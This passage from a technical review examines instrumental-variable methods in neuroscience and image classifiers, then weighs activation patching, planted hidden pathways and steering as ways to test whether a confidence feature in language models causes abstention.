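Lepperød and colleagues also tested the method on larger simulated networks with known connections. One set had networks of 200 neurons, half of them excitatory (making other neurons more likely to fire) and half inhibitory (making them less likely to). They stimulated five neurons and estimated their effects on the rest. The combined method did well when the neurons shared a moderate amount of outside excitation, but its errors grew as this shared input increased. Across 480 further networks that varied in size, connection strength and stimulation strength, its errors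 for excitatory connections were significantly smaller than those of cross-correlation or regression, even when the regression had the same difference-in-differences correction.

Average error could be misleading, however. Cross-correlation's average error fell as the shared excitation increased, but only because all its estimates shrank towards zero. It was consistently worse than the combined method at telling connected pairs from unconnected ones.

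For inhibitory connections, regression with the correction worked better than the instrument. An inhibitory spike has a visible effect only if the other neuron was about to fire. This is rare, so the data contain little information about these connections. The combined method also became less reliable when the light stimulated a larger share of the network.

The estimates took about a million pulses to settle. The earlier example shows why. If A fires 10 times a second, only about 2% of pulses arrive while it is refractory. Ten thousand pulses would include about 200 of these, and the standard error of C's firing rate after those 200 would be about 1.5 percentage points, which is more than the 1-point difference the method has to detect. A million pulses would reduce the standard error to about 0.15 points. At the simulated average of one pulse every 50 milliseconds, that takes nearly 14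 hours.

Lepperød and colleagues had no recordings with known connections and suitable stimulation, so they could not test the method on a real brain. They suggest starting with a cluster of about 10 stimulated neurons.

Refractoriness is specific to one cell, which makes exclusion more plausible than it is for a prompt, which reaches every later computation. However, a researcher can randomise a prompt but has to assume that refractoriness is independent of the rest of the network. A transformer also has no natural counterpart to the refractory period. A researcher could switch off one unit at random, but that would mean overwriting activations, which prompt instruments are meant to avoid.

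### Random stimulation of chosen neurons

An experimenter who could aim light at individual cells would have both randomisation and a specific target. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024) describes what this would allow in a fruit fly. Researchers have already mapped the fly's connectome, a wiring diagram of its brain that shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly they affect each other in a living fly.

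In the proposed experiment, lasers flicker at random and independently of one another, each driving particular neurons. Let L be the strength of one laser, scaled to have a variance of 1, M the activity of the neuron it drives, and Y the activity of another neuron one time step later. In a linear model,

Cov(M, L) = p and Cov(Y, L) = βp

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how much two quantities vary together. Dividing the second by the first gives β, the effect of M on Y.

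Other neurons may drive both M and Y, but their activity is unrelated to the laser's random flicker. With enough data, the covariance between their activity and the laser approaches zero and the estimate approaches the true effect, which makes the estimator consistent. Pospisil and colleagues also simulated two unconnected neurons that shared a slowly drifting input. The regression estimate converged to a positive effect, while the instrumental variable estimate converged to zero.

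To serve as an instrument, the laser only has to shift the neuron's activity at random, not control it completely. *A causal inference approach of monosynapses from spike trains* (2024) simulates two neurons that share an input but are not connected. Their firing remained strongly correlated during stimulation, so the stimulation did not fully control their activity. Incomplete control is less of a problem for the instrumental variable method than for a direct comparison of stimulated neurons.

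Pospisil and colleagues then simulated the whole fly brain, with 121,327 neurons. They made each neuron's true effect on another proportional to the number of synapses between them, stimulated one neuron, and estimated its effect on all the others. The estimates were right on average but very noisy. Only about 0.01% of pairs of neurons connect, so almost every true effect was zero, but noise made each of these estimates slightly different from zero. Together, these errors were so large that even the estimates from the longest simulated recording explained none of the variation in the true effects.

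The connectome offers a remedy, because neurons without a synapse between them are unlikely to affect each other directly. Pospisil and colleagues turned this into a Bayesian prior, a probability distribution for each effect before seeing the stimulation data. The prior's mean is proportional to the number of synapses, with a negative sign for inhibitory ones. Its variance is the size of that mean plus a small constant. For a single effect, the result is a weighted average:

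new estimate = (estimate from data / s² + prior mean / γ²) / (1 / s² + 1 / γ²)

where s is the standard error of the estimate from the data and γ² is the prior's variance.

Suppose the data give an effect of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.3, and the small constant is 0.0025. If the neurons have no synapse, the prior mean is 0 and the new estimate is only 0.008. If the synapse count implies an effect of 0.5, the prior is much wider and the new estimate is 0.33, close to the estimate from the data alone. The small constant allows enough data to outweigh the prior if the connectome missed a synapse, so the estimator remains consistent.

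With the prior, the squared error fell by at least a factor of 10, and the estimates explained most of the variation in the true effects. The test conditions were favourable, though. The true effects varied randomly around the prior's predictions, but the effect was always zero where a synapse was missing. Pospisil and colleagues also chose the best settings for the prior in advance, and tuned the simulated noise and laser strength so that the estimates would converge reasonably fast.

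A similar prior would probably help less with a language model. Researchers know a transformer's weights exactly, but most units connect to most units in the next layer, so there are few missing connections to exploit. A prior also reduces noise rather than bias, so it would not correct for a side effect such as familiarity.

Real neurons do not respond linearly. In a more realistic simulation, the estimate converged to the effect of a small push at the neurons' current voltages. Pospisil and colleagues therefore recommend stimulating as weakly as possible, because a stronger push averages the effect over more states. A prompt that moves a feature a long way also averages over more states, as the theory of local average effects implies.

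Pospisil and colleagues say that the necessary technologies exist, but that nobody has combined them in the fly. The experiment has to record neurons' voltages, stimulate the neurons separately within milliseconds, and match each one to the connectome. As with prompts, separating the effects of several neurons takes at least as many independent instruments as there are neurons. Separate lasers can provide these instruments, whereas different prompts tend to change many of the same features.

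### A test on recordings from mice

Jiang, Chen and Ding (2023), in *An instrumental variable method for point processes*, applied an instrument to data from an earlier experiment on how mice detect odours. On half of 160 trials with 8 mice, the experimenters shone a one-second light pulse on the olfactory bulb, which receives signals from the nose. They recorded spikes there and in the piriform cortex, which receives signals from the bulb.

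The pulse was the instrument, spikes in the bulb were the supposed cause, and spikes in the cortex were the outcome. The effect of a spike unfolds over time, so a single ratio can't describe it. Jiang and colleagues instead measured how the pulse changed activity in each region over time. They then fitted a smooth curve for how one spike in the bulb affects the cortex over time, choosing it so that its sum over all the extra spikes in the bulb closely matched the change in the cortex. They also proved that, in theory, this curve is still a kind of Wald ratio. After a Fourier transform, it equals the change in the cortex divided by the change in the bulb at each frequency.

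A spike in the bulb raised activity in the cortex for less than 0.1 seconds, then lowered it until about 0.4 seconds. This matches the original experimenters' conclusion that the cortex stabilises its response after first detecting an odour. A model that ignored hidden common causes did not match that conclusion. The agreement supports the method only modestly, because both analyses used the same experiment.

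Jiang and colleagues justify exclusion on the grounds that only the targeted neurons respond to the light. But *Nonparametric causal inference for optogenetics* (2024) points out that the laser can also heat the brain, which is why such experiments include control animals. The irrelevant sentence in the confidence example similarly controls for the effects of adding any sentence.

Exclusion is also easier to defend here because the supposed cause is activity in the whole bulb rather than in one neuron. The equivalent in a transformer would be to treat a large part of a layer as the cause, but that would reveal little about any single feature. The original experimenters also had to block signals from the cortex back to the bulb. This step is unnecessary in a transformer processing a fixed prompt, because later layers never affect earlier ones.

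### Instructions as instruments

*Identification of causal relations in neuroimaging data with latent confounders* (Grosse-Wentrup, Janzing and colleagues, 2015) used randomised instructions, the closest match to a prompt, to study whether the right superior parietal cortex affects the medial prefrontal cortex. Three volunteers had learned to control the strength of fast electrical rhythms in the parietal region, with live feedback from electrodes on the scalp. On each trial, the screen told them to strengthen or weaken these rhythms.

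An instruction enters through the eyes and could affect the prefrontal cortex in many ways. For example, raising the rhythm might take more effort than lowering it. Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues therefore tested exclusion instead of assuming it. They inferred that the first region affects the prefrontal cortex if the instruction changes activity in both but doesn't help predict prefrontal activity once activity in the first region is known. The recordings met both conditions.

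A valid instrument usually fails this test when there is confounding. In the confidence example, among questions that reach the same level of confidence, those that needed the relevant sentence to get there were probably harder to begin with. If difficulty also affects abstention by another route, the sentence will predict abstention at equal confidence, and so fail the test, even though it affects abstention only through confidence.

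Passing the test therefore suggests that there is neither a side effect nor confounding, in which case an ordinary regression would have been enough. Failing it does not show which of the two is present. Most prompt instruments would probably fail, since one text sets all of a transformer's activations.

A pass can also result from too little data, because the test counts a failure to detect dependence as independence. In simulations with at least 30 trials per instruction, the recommended settings wrongly indicated an effect less than 1.5% of the time. Those simulations did not include hidden common causes.

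### Image classifiers

In image recognition, researchers have used instruments mainly to defend against adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an image that a classifier gets wrong because of changes too small for people to notice.

Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, blame confounding for image classifiers' vulnerability to adversarial attacks. If a certain texture often appears alongside a certain object, the classifier learns to rely on the texture, and an attacker can alter it. Their instrument is a mask that mimics the retina by sampling an image densely around one point and sparsely elsewhere. They trained the classifier on each image with the mask centred on nine points in turn, and penalised it unless its internal response grew in proportion to how much of the image the mask showed.

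Like a prompt change, the mask is applied to the input and is independent of the input's content. But the supposed cause is the image, not an internal unit. Tang and colleagues argue that the mask affects the prediction only through genuine features of the object, because different masks do not affect misleading patterns consistently. They did not test this directly, and a mask that hides part of an object also hides its texture.

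They measured how well the classifier withstood attacks. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, an ordinary classifier got 0% right under a strong attack, and theirs got 23.1%. A classifier trained with the masks but without the penalty got 18.3%, so most of the gain came from varying the images rather than from the instrumental variable part of the method. Better resistance to attack also does not establish exclusion.

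In *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network*, Kim, Lee and Ro (2023) ran each image through a classifier before and after an attack. Their instrument was the resulting change in the activations of the last convolutional layer, and the supposed cause was the full set of activations after the attack. They then trained one network to extract the features that support the correct answer, against a second network trained to find the worst distortions. Using these features in training improved several existing defences, in one case raising a classifier's accuracy under a strong combination of attacks from 40.7% to 42.7%.

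Kim and colleagues did check exclusion. They passed only the change in activations through the rest of the network, and accuracy was 0.0% for all nine combinations of network and dataset. They concluded that the change has no direct influence on the prediction. But one of the datasets has ten equally common classes, so random guessing would score about 10%. A score of 0.0% suggests that the change does carry information about the correct class and makes the network less likely to predict it.

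Their instrument has a more basic problem with independence. Each attack is tailored to a particular image, so the change it causes depends on the original activations, which also affect the prediction. Randomly assigned prompt changes avoid this problem. Exclusion is less of an issue in their setup because the supposed cause is the layer's entire output.

Some later work uses instruments to learn which features matter. *Learning Treatment Representations for Downstream Instrumental Variable Regression* (2025) tested this on artificial images of coloured digits, where the outcome depended only on colour. With enough dimensions to represent the digits' shape as well, the method recovered the direction in which colour affected the outcome. The instruments were valid by construction, but researchers cannot assume that real prompts are valid instruments.

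ZNet, the instrument-finding network from Dean and colleagues, faces the same difficulty. Its training rewards measurable signs of relevance and exclusion, but these cannot rule out that the instrument also affects the outcome through an unmeasured variable.

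## Evidence from activation patching

Activation patching can change the confidence feature at one layer and leave every other activation in that layer unchanged, so a researcher doesn't have to find a prompt that changes only confidence. The main objection is that patching may put the model in states that ordinary text never produces. Recent experiments make it possible to judge how serious that objection is.

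### What a patch estimates

As before, the layer is in state (M₀, R₀) with the control sentence and (M₁, R₁) with the relevant one, where M is the confidence feature and R is the rest of the layer. To patch, the researcher repeats the control run with M₁ in place of M₀ and records

h(M₁, R₀) − h(M₀, R₀)

The exclusion restriction holds by construction because the rest of the layer stays at R₀. A weak first stage isn't a problem either, since the researcher chooses the size of the change.

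In the earlier linear example, where familiarity inflated the Wald ratio to 0.7, the patch raises the log-odds of answering by 1.0. Dividing that increase by the 2-unit change in confidence gives the true effect of 0.5.

The result still describes the direction, which may mix confidence with a leaning towards abstention.

The researcher can also patch the other way by putting M₀ into the run with the relevant sentence and recording h(M₁, R₁) − h(M₀, R₁). If the relevant sentence is the baseline of interest, the first version is called denoising and the second noising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe noising as the current default for measuring a component's importance. Both versions give 1.0 in the linear example, but they can differ a lot in a real network.

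### States that no text produces

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant and colleagues prove that mixing coordinates from natural states usually creates some unnatural ones. Suppose ordinary activations fill a disc of radius 1, with confidence on one axis and familiarity on the other. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Combining the confidence of the first with the familiarity of the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre.

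More generally, patching always stays in the natural set only if every value of each coordinate occurs with every combination of the others. Among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only a box with sides parallel to the axes satisfies this. Confidence and familiarity would not meet this condition if they rise and fall together in ordinary text. That is also when a researcher most needs to separate them, so the most informative patches tend to be the least natural. However, the proof shows only that some pairs of texts produce an unnatural state, and a typical pair may not.

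Grant and colleagues then measured the problem for three methods in Llama-based models. The first adds the average difference between two groups of activations. The second replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The third is a version of distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find directions along which swapping activations between runs changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. The researchers compared natural and altered activations using earth mover's distance, which is roughly the smallest average distance that points in one set must move to match the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations.

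The interventions on Gemma 3 in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* kept activations closer to normal. After steering, patching or adding noise, the activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, where 1 means the same direction, and their length changed by at most about 10%. Natural activations at the same position differed in length by about as much, but their cosine similarity was usually at least 0.997. A similarity above 0.99 therefore does not quite show that the altered activations stayed within the natural range of directions.

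The interventions moved activations about as far at the next token, but their effect on the model's stated confidence was markedly different there. General disruption is therefore an unlikely explanation, although a hidden pathway could be specific to one token.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An unnatural state does not always matter. Grant and colleagues call divergence from natural states harmless if it lies in directions that do not affect later computation, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that affects the conclusion.

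Their example of a hidden pathway is a network with three hidden units that classifies an input as A if any of them fires, and otherwise as B. The first two units each fire for one kind of A input, and the third never fires on natural inputs. Adding the average difference between A and B to the two natural B states makes the network classify both as A. In one case the first unit fires, as it does for some natural A inputs. In the other, only the third unit fires, so the network gives the expected answer through a pathway it never uses on natural inputs.

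Grant and colleagues point out that the second change disappears if they first move the altered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. They take this as confirmation that divergence caused the change. But the nearest mixture is the midpoint between the two natural A states. No input produces that midpoint either, and the network does not classify it as A, so moving a state back towards natural ones does not necessarily make it natural.

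An altered state can also seem harmless in every context the researcher tests and still change the output in another. Someone who wants to explain the model's ordinary behaviour should care which route the effect takes through the model, though someone who only wants to control the model may not.

Grant and colleagues reduce divergence by adding a penalty to the training of distributed alignment search. The penalty keeps each altered activation close to the average of natural activations that have the properties the intervention is meant to produce. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without making the intervention less accurate. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on the penalty alone instead of on the behaviour reduced the distance along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007. The directions found this way also worked better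 on classes not used in training.

The penalty cannot help with an ordinary patch because there is no training step. It also reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues concede that a hidden pathway may still be active even when the distance is smaller.

### The subspace illusion

The dispute over hidden pathways began when *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a single direction can produce the expected output even if the network never uses that direction to compute it.

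Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x from input to output. Its three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but is always 0, so only the third carries x to the output.

We now patch along the direction that combines the first two units equally. With an input of 1 and a value taken from a run on 5, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced the number itself. The difference between the two runs came from the first unit, and the patch moved part of it to the second unit, which is normally inactive.

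The GPT-2 experiments in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* used indirect object identification. In this task, the model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave something to someone, and should answer "Mary". Distributed alignment search found a direction in a feed-forward network, and patching along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average, measured in log-odds. Patching the entire feed-forward network at that layer slightly increased the preference, by 8%. Patching along the direction without the part that the output weights map to zero reduced the preference by only 13.5%.

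Patching a direction in the residual stream worked much better. It reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average, and still reduced it by 127.5% with the ignored part of the direction removed. The confidence direction in Gemma is also in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test also rejects sound directions. In the copying network, they removed the part of the third unit's direction that the output weights ignore, and only 20% of the effect remained.

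Their calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than the original, which weakens the patch. Rescaling the direction to its original length restores the whole effect. But rescaling does the same for the illusory direction, so the rescaled test cannot distinguish the two in this network either. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the directions.

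Wu and colleagues had a stronger objection to the experiments on real models. The patch to the feed-forward network changed only 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, compared with about 85% in some of their own work on another model, so they doubted that Makelov and colleagues had found anything. Makelov and colleagues think a partial shift is still meaningful, because several components may carry the same information. GPT-2's average preference between answers was about 3.5 in log-odds, and the patch reduced it by 46.7%, which is sizeable even if it rarely changes the answer. But in the test of factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction would probably not work for any other fact.

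Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion" because a dormant pathway is a real property of the network. Their objection is fair if the claim is about what the network could do. But a claim about how the network handles ordinary text also requires that the network use the pathway on such text, and neither side had a way to check this for each successful patch.

### Planting hidden pathways

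*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) made this check possible by adding hidden pathways to four existing models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models chose between "is" and "are" in one task and between "he" and "she" in the other. Each added unit stayed at zero unless activity along some direction exceeded, by a margin, the highest value that activity reached on any benchmark prompt. The added units therefore didn't change the models' decisions on those prompts, but an intervention could activate the units.

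Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations of model, task, layer and pathway. After each intervention, they switched off the planted pathways. If the intervention had produced the intended answer and switching off the pathways reversed it, they counted the intervention as a wrong-mechanism success.

They planted four kinds of pathway. The first used new units that wrote directly to the output. The second pushed a single existing neuron outside its usual range, and the third spread that push over 64 neurons. The fourth, which was the hardest to detect, spread it over 128 neurons but kept each within its usual range, so only the combination of values was unusual.

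Researchers had hoped to detect such failures by measuring how far an altered activation was from natural ones. Liu and Chen scored this and other methods by the probability that each rated a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the range of average scores across models and tasks.

| Planted pathway | Distance to nearest natural activation | Clamping | Projection and clamping |
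|---|---|---|---|
| New silent units | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| One existing neuron | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| 64 existing neurons | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| 128 neurons within range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance was often worse than guessing. In those cases, the wrong-mechanism successes were closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted pathways let small changes alter the decision, while genuine successes often needed larger changes. If so, the result depends partly on how strong they made the pathways, and distance might perform better with weaker ones.

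Distance was more useful across all interventions, including failed ones. In this full set, it typically scored about 0.7 at identifying interventions dominated by a planted pathway. But researchers usually base causal claims on the interventions that worked.

*reward-lens* (2026), an interpretability library for models that score text, already relies on Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activations naturally vary in each direction. The library labels a patch pernicious if it is too far from natural activations and has at least 10% of the original effect. In Liu and Chen's benchmark, Mahalanobis distance scored from 0.28 to 0.82 among successes. Adding an effect-size threshold would not help much, since genuine successes also have large effects.

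### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen's own detector uses the neurons that come after the intervention. They record the range of each later neuron's activations on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, then repeat the intervention with those neurons clamped to their ranges. The score is the resulting drop in preference for the answer, divided by the typical preference on natural prompts.

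For example, suppose a patch produces a log-odds preference of 4, clamping reduces it to 1, and natural prompts typically produce a preference of 3. The score is (4 − 1) / 3 = 1, so activity outside the natural range accounted for as much of a preference as a typical prompt produces.

Clamping scored at least 0.82 whenever individual neurons left their ranges. This is a fairly easy test, because the detector looks for exactly that kind of activity. For new silent units, clamping is almost the same as switching the pathway off, which is how Liu and Chen determined the right answer.

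Clamping did much worse when every neuron stayed in range, scoring between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Liu and Chen therefore tried first projecting each layer's activations onto the patterns found in similar natural runs. This raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's choice between "is" and "are". The score was still only 0.48 for Qwen's pronouns and 0.57 for GPT-2's, so there is no reliable test for pathways of this kind.

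The benchmark also showed that optimisation tends to find hidden pathways. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen trained distributed alignment search on models with planted pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range. These pathways supplied most of the preference in 81% to 100% of the search's successes. On the choice between "is" and "are", the figure was 0.2% to 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen.

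A training penalty on unnatural activity in later layers reduced the pronoun figure for GPT-2 from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the intervention still succeeded on 87% to 89% of examples. When the researchers barred the search from the directions GPT-2 ordinarily used, the penalty failed, and at least 92% of the remaining successes still depended mainly on planted pathways. A search that succeeds after the genuine directions have been excluded is therefore poor evidence that the model has a second natural mechanism.

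### How often unmodified models show the problem

Experiments with planted pathways show what could go wrong, but not how often it does. Liu and Chen therefore applied the clamping test to unmodified models, adding the indirect object identification task for all but Pythia-1.4B. They counted a successful patch as suspicious if activity outside the natural range contributed more than the size of a typical natural preference.

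In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions were suspicious in any task. These interventions included copying a whole activation vector, adding an average difference, and swapping a learned direction. In Qwen, the only suspicious successes with these methods were 2 of the 808 with learned directions at the final token, which round to zero in the averages.

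Restricted searches produced suspicious successes in Qwen but not in Pythia-6.9B. In Pythia-6.9B, Liu and Chen excluded the direction found by an ordinary search and the one along which activations varied most. The search still succeeded 2,232 times across the three tasks, never suspiciously. In Qwen, the same restriction produced 154 successes on the choice between "is" and "are", and 49 of them (about 32%) were suspicious. When the search excluded the four main directions of variation instead of one, 47 of 155 successes (about 30%) were suspicious. Liu and Chen call the suspicious successes candidates, because nobody knows the correct mechanism in an unmodified model and later layers may compensate when neurons are clamped.

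The 2,232 clean successes give almost no information about unusual combinations of neuron values that are each within range, because the threshold rarely detects them. In models with planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes that pushed individual neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that used unusual in-range combinations. For Pythia-6.9B, it caught 0.3% of the in-range cases on pronouns and none on "is" and "are". The test also examined only feed-forward neurons at the final token, so it missed pathways through attention or other positions, and it covered only every second layer in the two largest models.

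### What this does to the case for prompts

These results weaken the argument that researchers need prompt instruments because patching is generally unreliable. If most ordinary patches worked through hidden pathways, almost any causal claim would need separate evidence from text. Liu and Chen found little sign of this for standard interventions, at least where it would be visible in individual neurons. By contrast, experiments on prompt edits show that side effects are common. Exclusion violations in a prompt experiment therefore seem a more immediate worry than hidden pathways in a modest patch along a direction chosen in advance.

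Patching is most doubtful, and the case for prompts is strongest, when the patch relies on optimised directions, restricted searches or unusually large changes, because each creates more opportunities for a hidden pathway. For example, Liu and Chen tested Pythia models containing planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range. On the pronoun task, they took directions learned from the unmodified model and scaled the swap by a factor between 0.2 and 4. The planted pathways dominated 39% to 63% of the successes, even though the search had never encountered them.

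An ordinary prompt cannot activate a hidden pathway, because such a pathway is by definition inactive on ordinary text. It would also avoid unusual combinations of in-range activations, which no current detector reliably finds. An optimised, garbled prompt could do either. Even an ordinary prompt leaves the exclusion problem unsolved, because it may affect the output through features other than the chosen one. A prompt experiment can therefore confirm that a change occurs naturally without showing that the chosen feature caused it.

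### When the rest of the layer changes the effect

Patching can also give different answers because the feature's effect depends on the rest of the layer. Such an interaction can occur even when every state is natural.

Suppose familiarity makes the model rely more on confidence. The table gives made-up changes in the log-odds of answering, compared with the control run.

| | Familiarity unchanged | Familiarity raised by 2 |
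|---|---|---|
| Confidence unchanged | 0 | 0.4 |
| Confidence raised by 2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Patching the higher confidence into the control run gives an effect of 1.0, or 0.5 per unit. Patching the lower confidence into the run with the relevant sentence gives 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4, or 0.7 per unit. The total effects differ by 0.4 because confidence and familiarity interact. Both patches correctly measure the effect of confidence, but at different levels of familiarity.

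The prompt change raises the log-odds by 1.8, so the Wald ratio is 0.9. This ratio includes the interaction as well as the direct effect of familiarity. Prompt instruments therefore don't avoid this problem, and researchers can detect it more easily with patching, because they can fill in all four cells and calculate the interaction.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how much the component changes, how much the activations that bypass it change, and how sharply the later computation curves between the states. In the table, halving both changes would reduce the interaction from 0.4 to 0.1. If the later computation is linear, there is no interaction, however large the changes are. When the researchers gradually moved the activations of six attention heads in GPT-2 towards their values from another prompt, the interaction grew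 roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

The two directions of patching therefore agree best when the two prompts are similar. For prompts that differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural, the rankings of attention heads had a correlation of 0.996. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.919 when the other prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it contained no repeated name. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with no repeated name was 0.15.

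A researcher who uses only noising can greatly underestimate what a head can do. For one head that copies names, putting its activation into the other run increased the preference for the correct name by 2.575. Removing it from the original run (noising) reduced the preference by only 0.294, because an interaction of −2.281 offset most of the effect.

Smaller differences between prompts are not always better, though. Some heads in GPT-2 detect repeated names, and patching them had an effect only because the other prompt contained no repetition. Swapping the names kept the interaction small but hid several of these heads. A prompt instrument has a similar problem. It must change the feature enough to measure the feature's effect, but larger changes can also create larger interactions.

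### Self-repair and overdetermination

Removing a component can also have little effect because other components compensate, which researchers call self-repair. In GPT-2, Kevin Wang and colleagues found backup heads for the heads that copy names, but only by disabling whole groups at once. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that one backup's effect on the preference for the correct name rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the main name-copying heads were disabled. Three other supposed backups had almost the same effect either way, so they seem to contribute separately instead of replacing the main heads.

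A similar problem arises when an outcome has two sufficient causes (overdetermination). Suppose a model abstains if its confidence is low or the topic is unfamiliar, and both are true of a question. Patching in higher confidence alone has no effect, because the topic is still unfamiliar. But if adding a relevant sentence to the prompt both raises confidence and makes the topic familiar, patching low confidence into that run has a large effect, because the model abstains again. The prompt change also has a large effect, but we can't tell from it that low confidence was only one of two causes of abstention.

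Vaidyanathan and colleagues expect overdetermination to be common because neural networks are so redundant. Testing pairs of components would catch the simplest cases. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs, but a complete search would have to cover about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets of heads.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the components that compensate during self-repair are also active when nothing is patched. These components oppose the original signal, so removing the signal also removes their opposition. The paper offers this as an alternative to the explanation that patching disturbs the model and triggers a response that would not occur on ordinary text.

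Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true and false statements in four instruction-tuned models. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They changed these neurons by a measured dose, where +1 leaves a neuron as it was, 0 sets it midway between its values for the true and false versions of a statement, and −1 swaps in its value for the opposite version.

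Zero ablation, the common practice of setting a neuron to zero, can be a much larger intervention than it appears. Suppose a neuron has the value 4 for the true version and 2 for the false one. For the true version, a dose of 0 would set it to 3 and a dose of −1 would set it to 2. Setting it to zero is a dose of −3, which takes it far past its value for the false version. The dose can be very large when the neuron's values for the two versions are close.

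Between doses of −1 and +1, the contribution of most later components changed roughly linearly with the dose. Of 81 components that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a reliable slope, of which 52 worked against the main signal and 16 passed it on. Lines fitted at three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variation at intermediate doses, depending on the model. A backup that switched on only at some threshold would have produced a bend.

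If Ahmad and colleagues are right, ordinary text also triggers this compensation. A prompt that lowers confidence would weaken any components that oppose the confidence signal, just as a patch of the same size would. Both methods would then correctly count later-layer compensation as part of the feature's total effect. Prompts would have an advantage only if some backup components respond solely to unnatural changes.

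The evidence comes mainly from one kind of true-or-false question and from components chosen because their output weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth. Ahmad and colleagues also examined indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern. The other three did not, so a constant opposing signal may not explain every case of self-repair.

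## Evidence from steering

Steering adds a chosen amount of a feature to the model's activations, so the researcher doesn't need a second run to copy activations from or a prompt that raises the feature. Steering experiments provide the most direct evidence that confidence affects abstention. It is less clear what their steering vectors represent, and a recent theorem shows that steered states almost never match a state that a prompt produces.

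### What a steering experiment estimates

In the earlier notation, steering with strength α measures

h(M₀ + α, R₀) − h(M₀, R₀)

The rest of the layer stays at R₀, so exclusion holds by construction, as it does with patching. But patching sets the confidence on each question to its value in another run, whereas steering adds the same amount on every question, even where confidence is already high. If confidence ranges from −2 to 2 on ordinary text, adding 1.5 to a confidence of 1 gives 2.5, which is outside that range.

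Steering gives every question the same dose, so its estimate weights all questions equally. In the earlier example with obscure and well-known questions, steering would give the plain average effect of 0.6, while the prompt gave 0.8 because it moved confidence more on obscure questions. The two estimates can therefore differ even if both are correct.

Researchers can measure a dose-response curve by repeating the steering experiment at several strengths in both directions. If the output changes in proportion to the strength when the strength is small, the slope near zero describes what the feature does close to the model's ordinary states. If nothing happens until the strength is very large, the result is weak evidence about what the feature does on ordinary text. But a smooth curve doesn't show what the direction represents, because a vector that only pushed the model towards the word "abstain"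 would also produce one.

Large doses can also damage the model. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that activations usually stay near a curved surface, or manifold, and that capability declines as steering pushes them away from it. A dose-response curve that bends at high doses may therefore reflect general damage instead of the feature's effect. Measuring accuracy at every dose helps distinguish the two.

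### The confidence study, phase by phase

Kumaran and colleagues divided their study into four phases, and only one of them edits activations.

| Phase | Prompt | Edit to activations | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question with four options | None | Measure confidence before abstaining is possible |
| 2 | Adds an option to abstain | None | See whether confidence predicts abstention |
| 3 | Same as phase 2 | Confidence vector added | See whether steering changes abstention |
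| 4 | Says to abstain below a stated confidence | None | See whether the stated threshold changes abstention |

The prompt-only phases covered four models, but only Gemma 3 27B was steered, because steering requires access to activations. Gemma answered 55.1% of the questions correctly in phase 1 and abstained on 27.2% in phase 2. Each additional 0.1 of phase 1 confidence was associated with 43% lower odds of abstaining. This is a correlation across questions. The change of prompt between phases cannot serve as an instrument for confidence, because every question received the same new option and the same warning to be careful.

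Phase 3 uses the vector described earlier, which the researchers built from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions. They used only questions that Gemma had answered correctly, and balanced the two groups so that no option number made up more than 28% of either. The difference between the groups' average activations should therefore not reflect whether the answer was right or where it appeared in the list.

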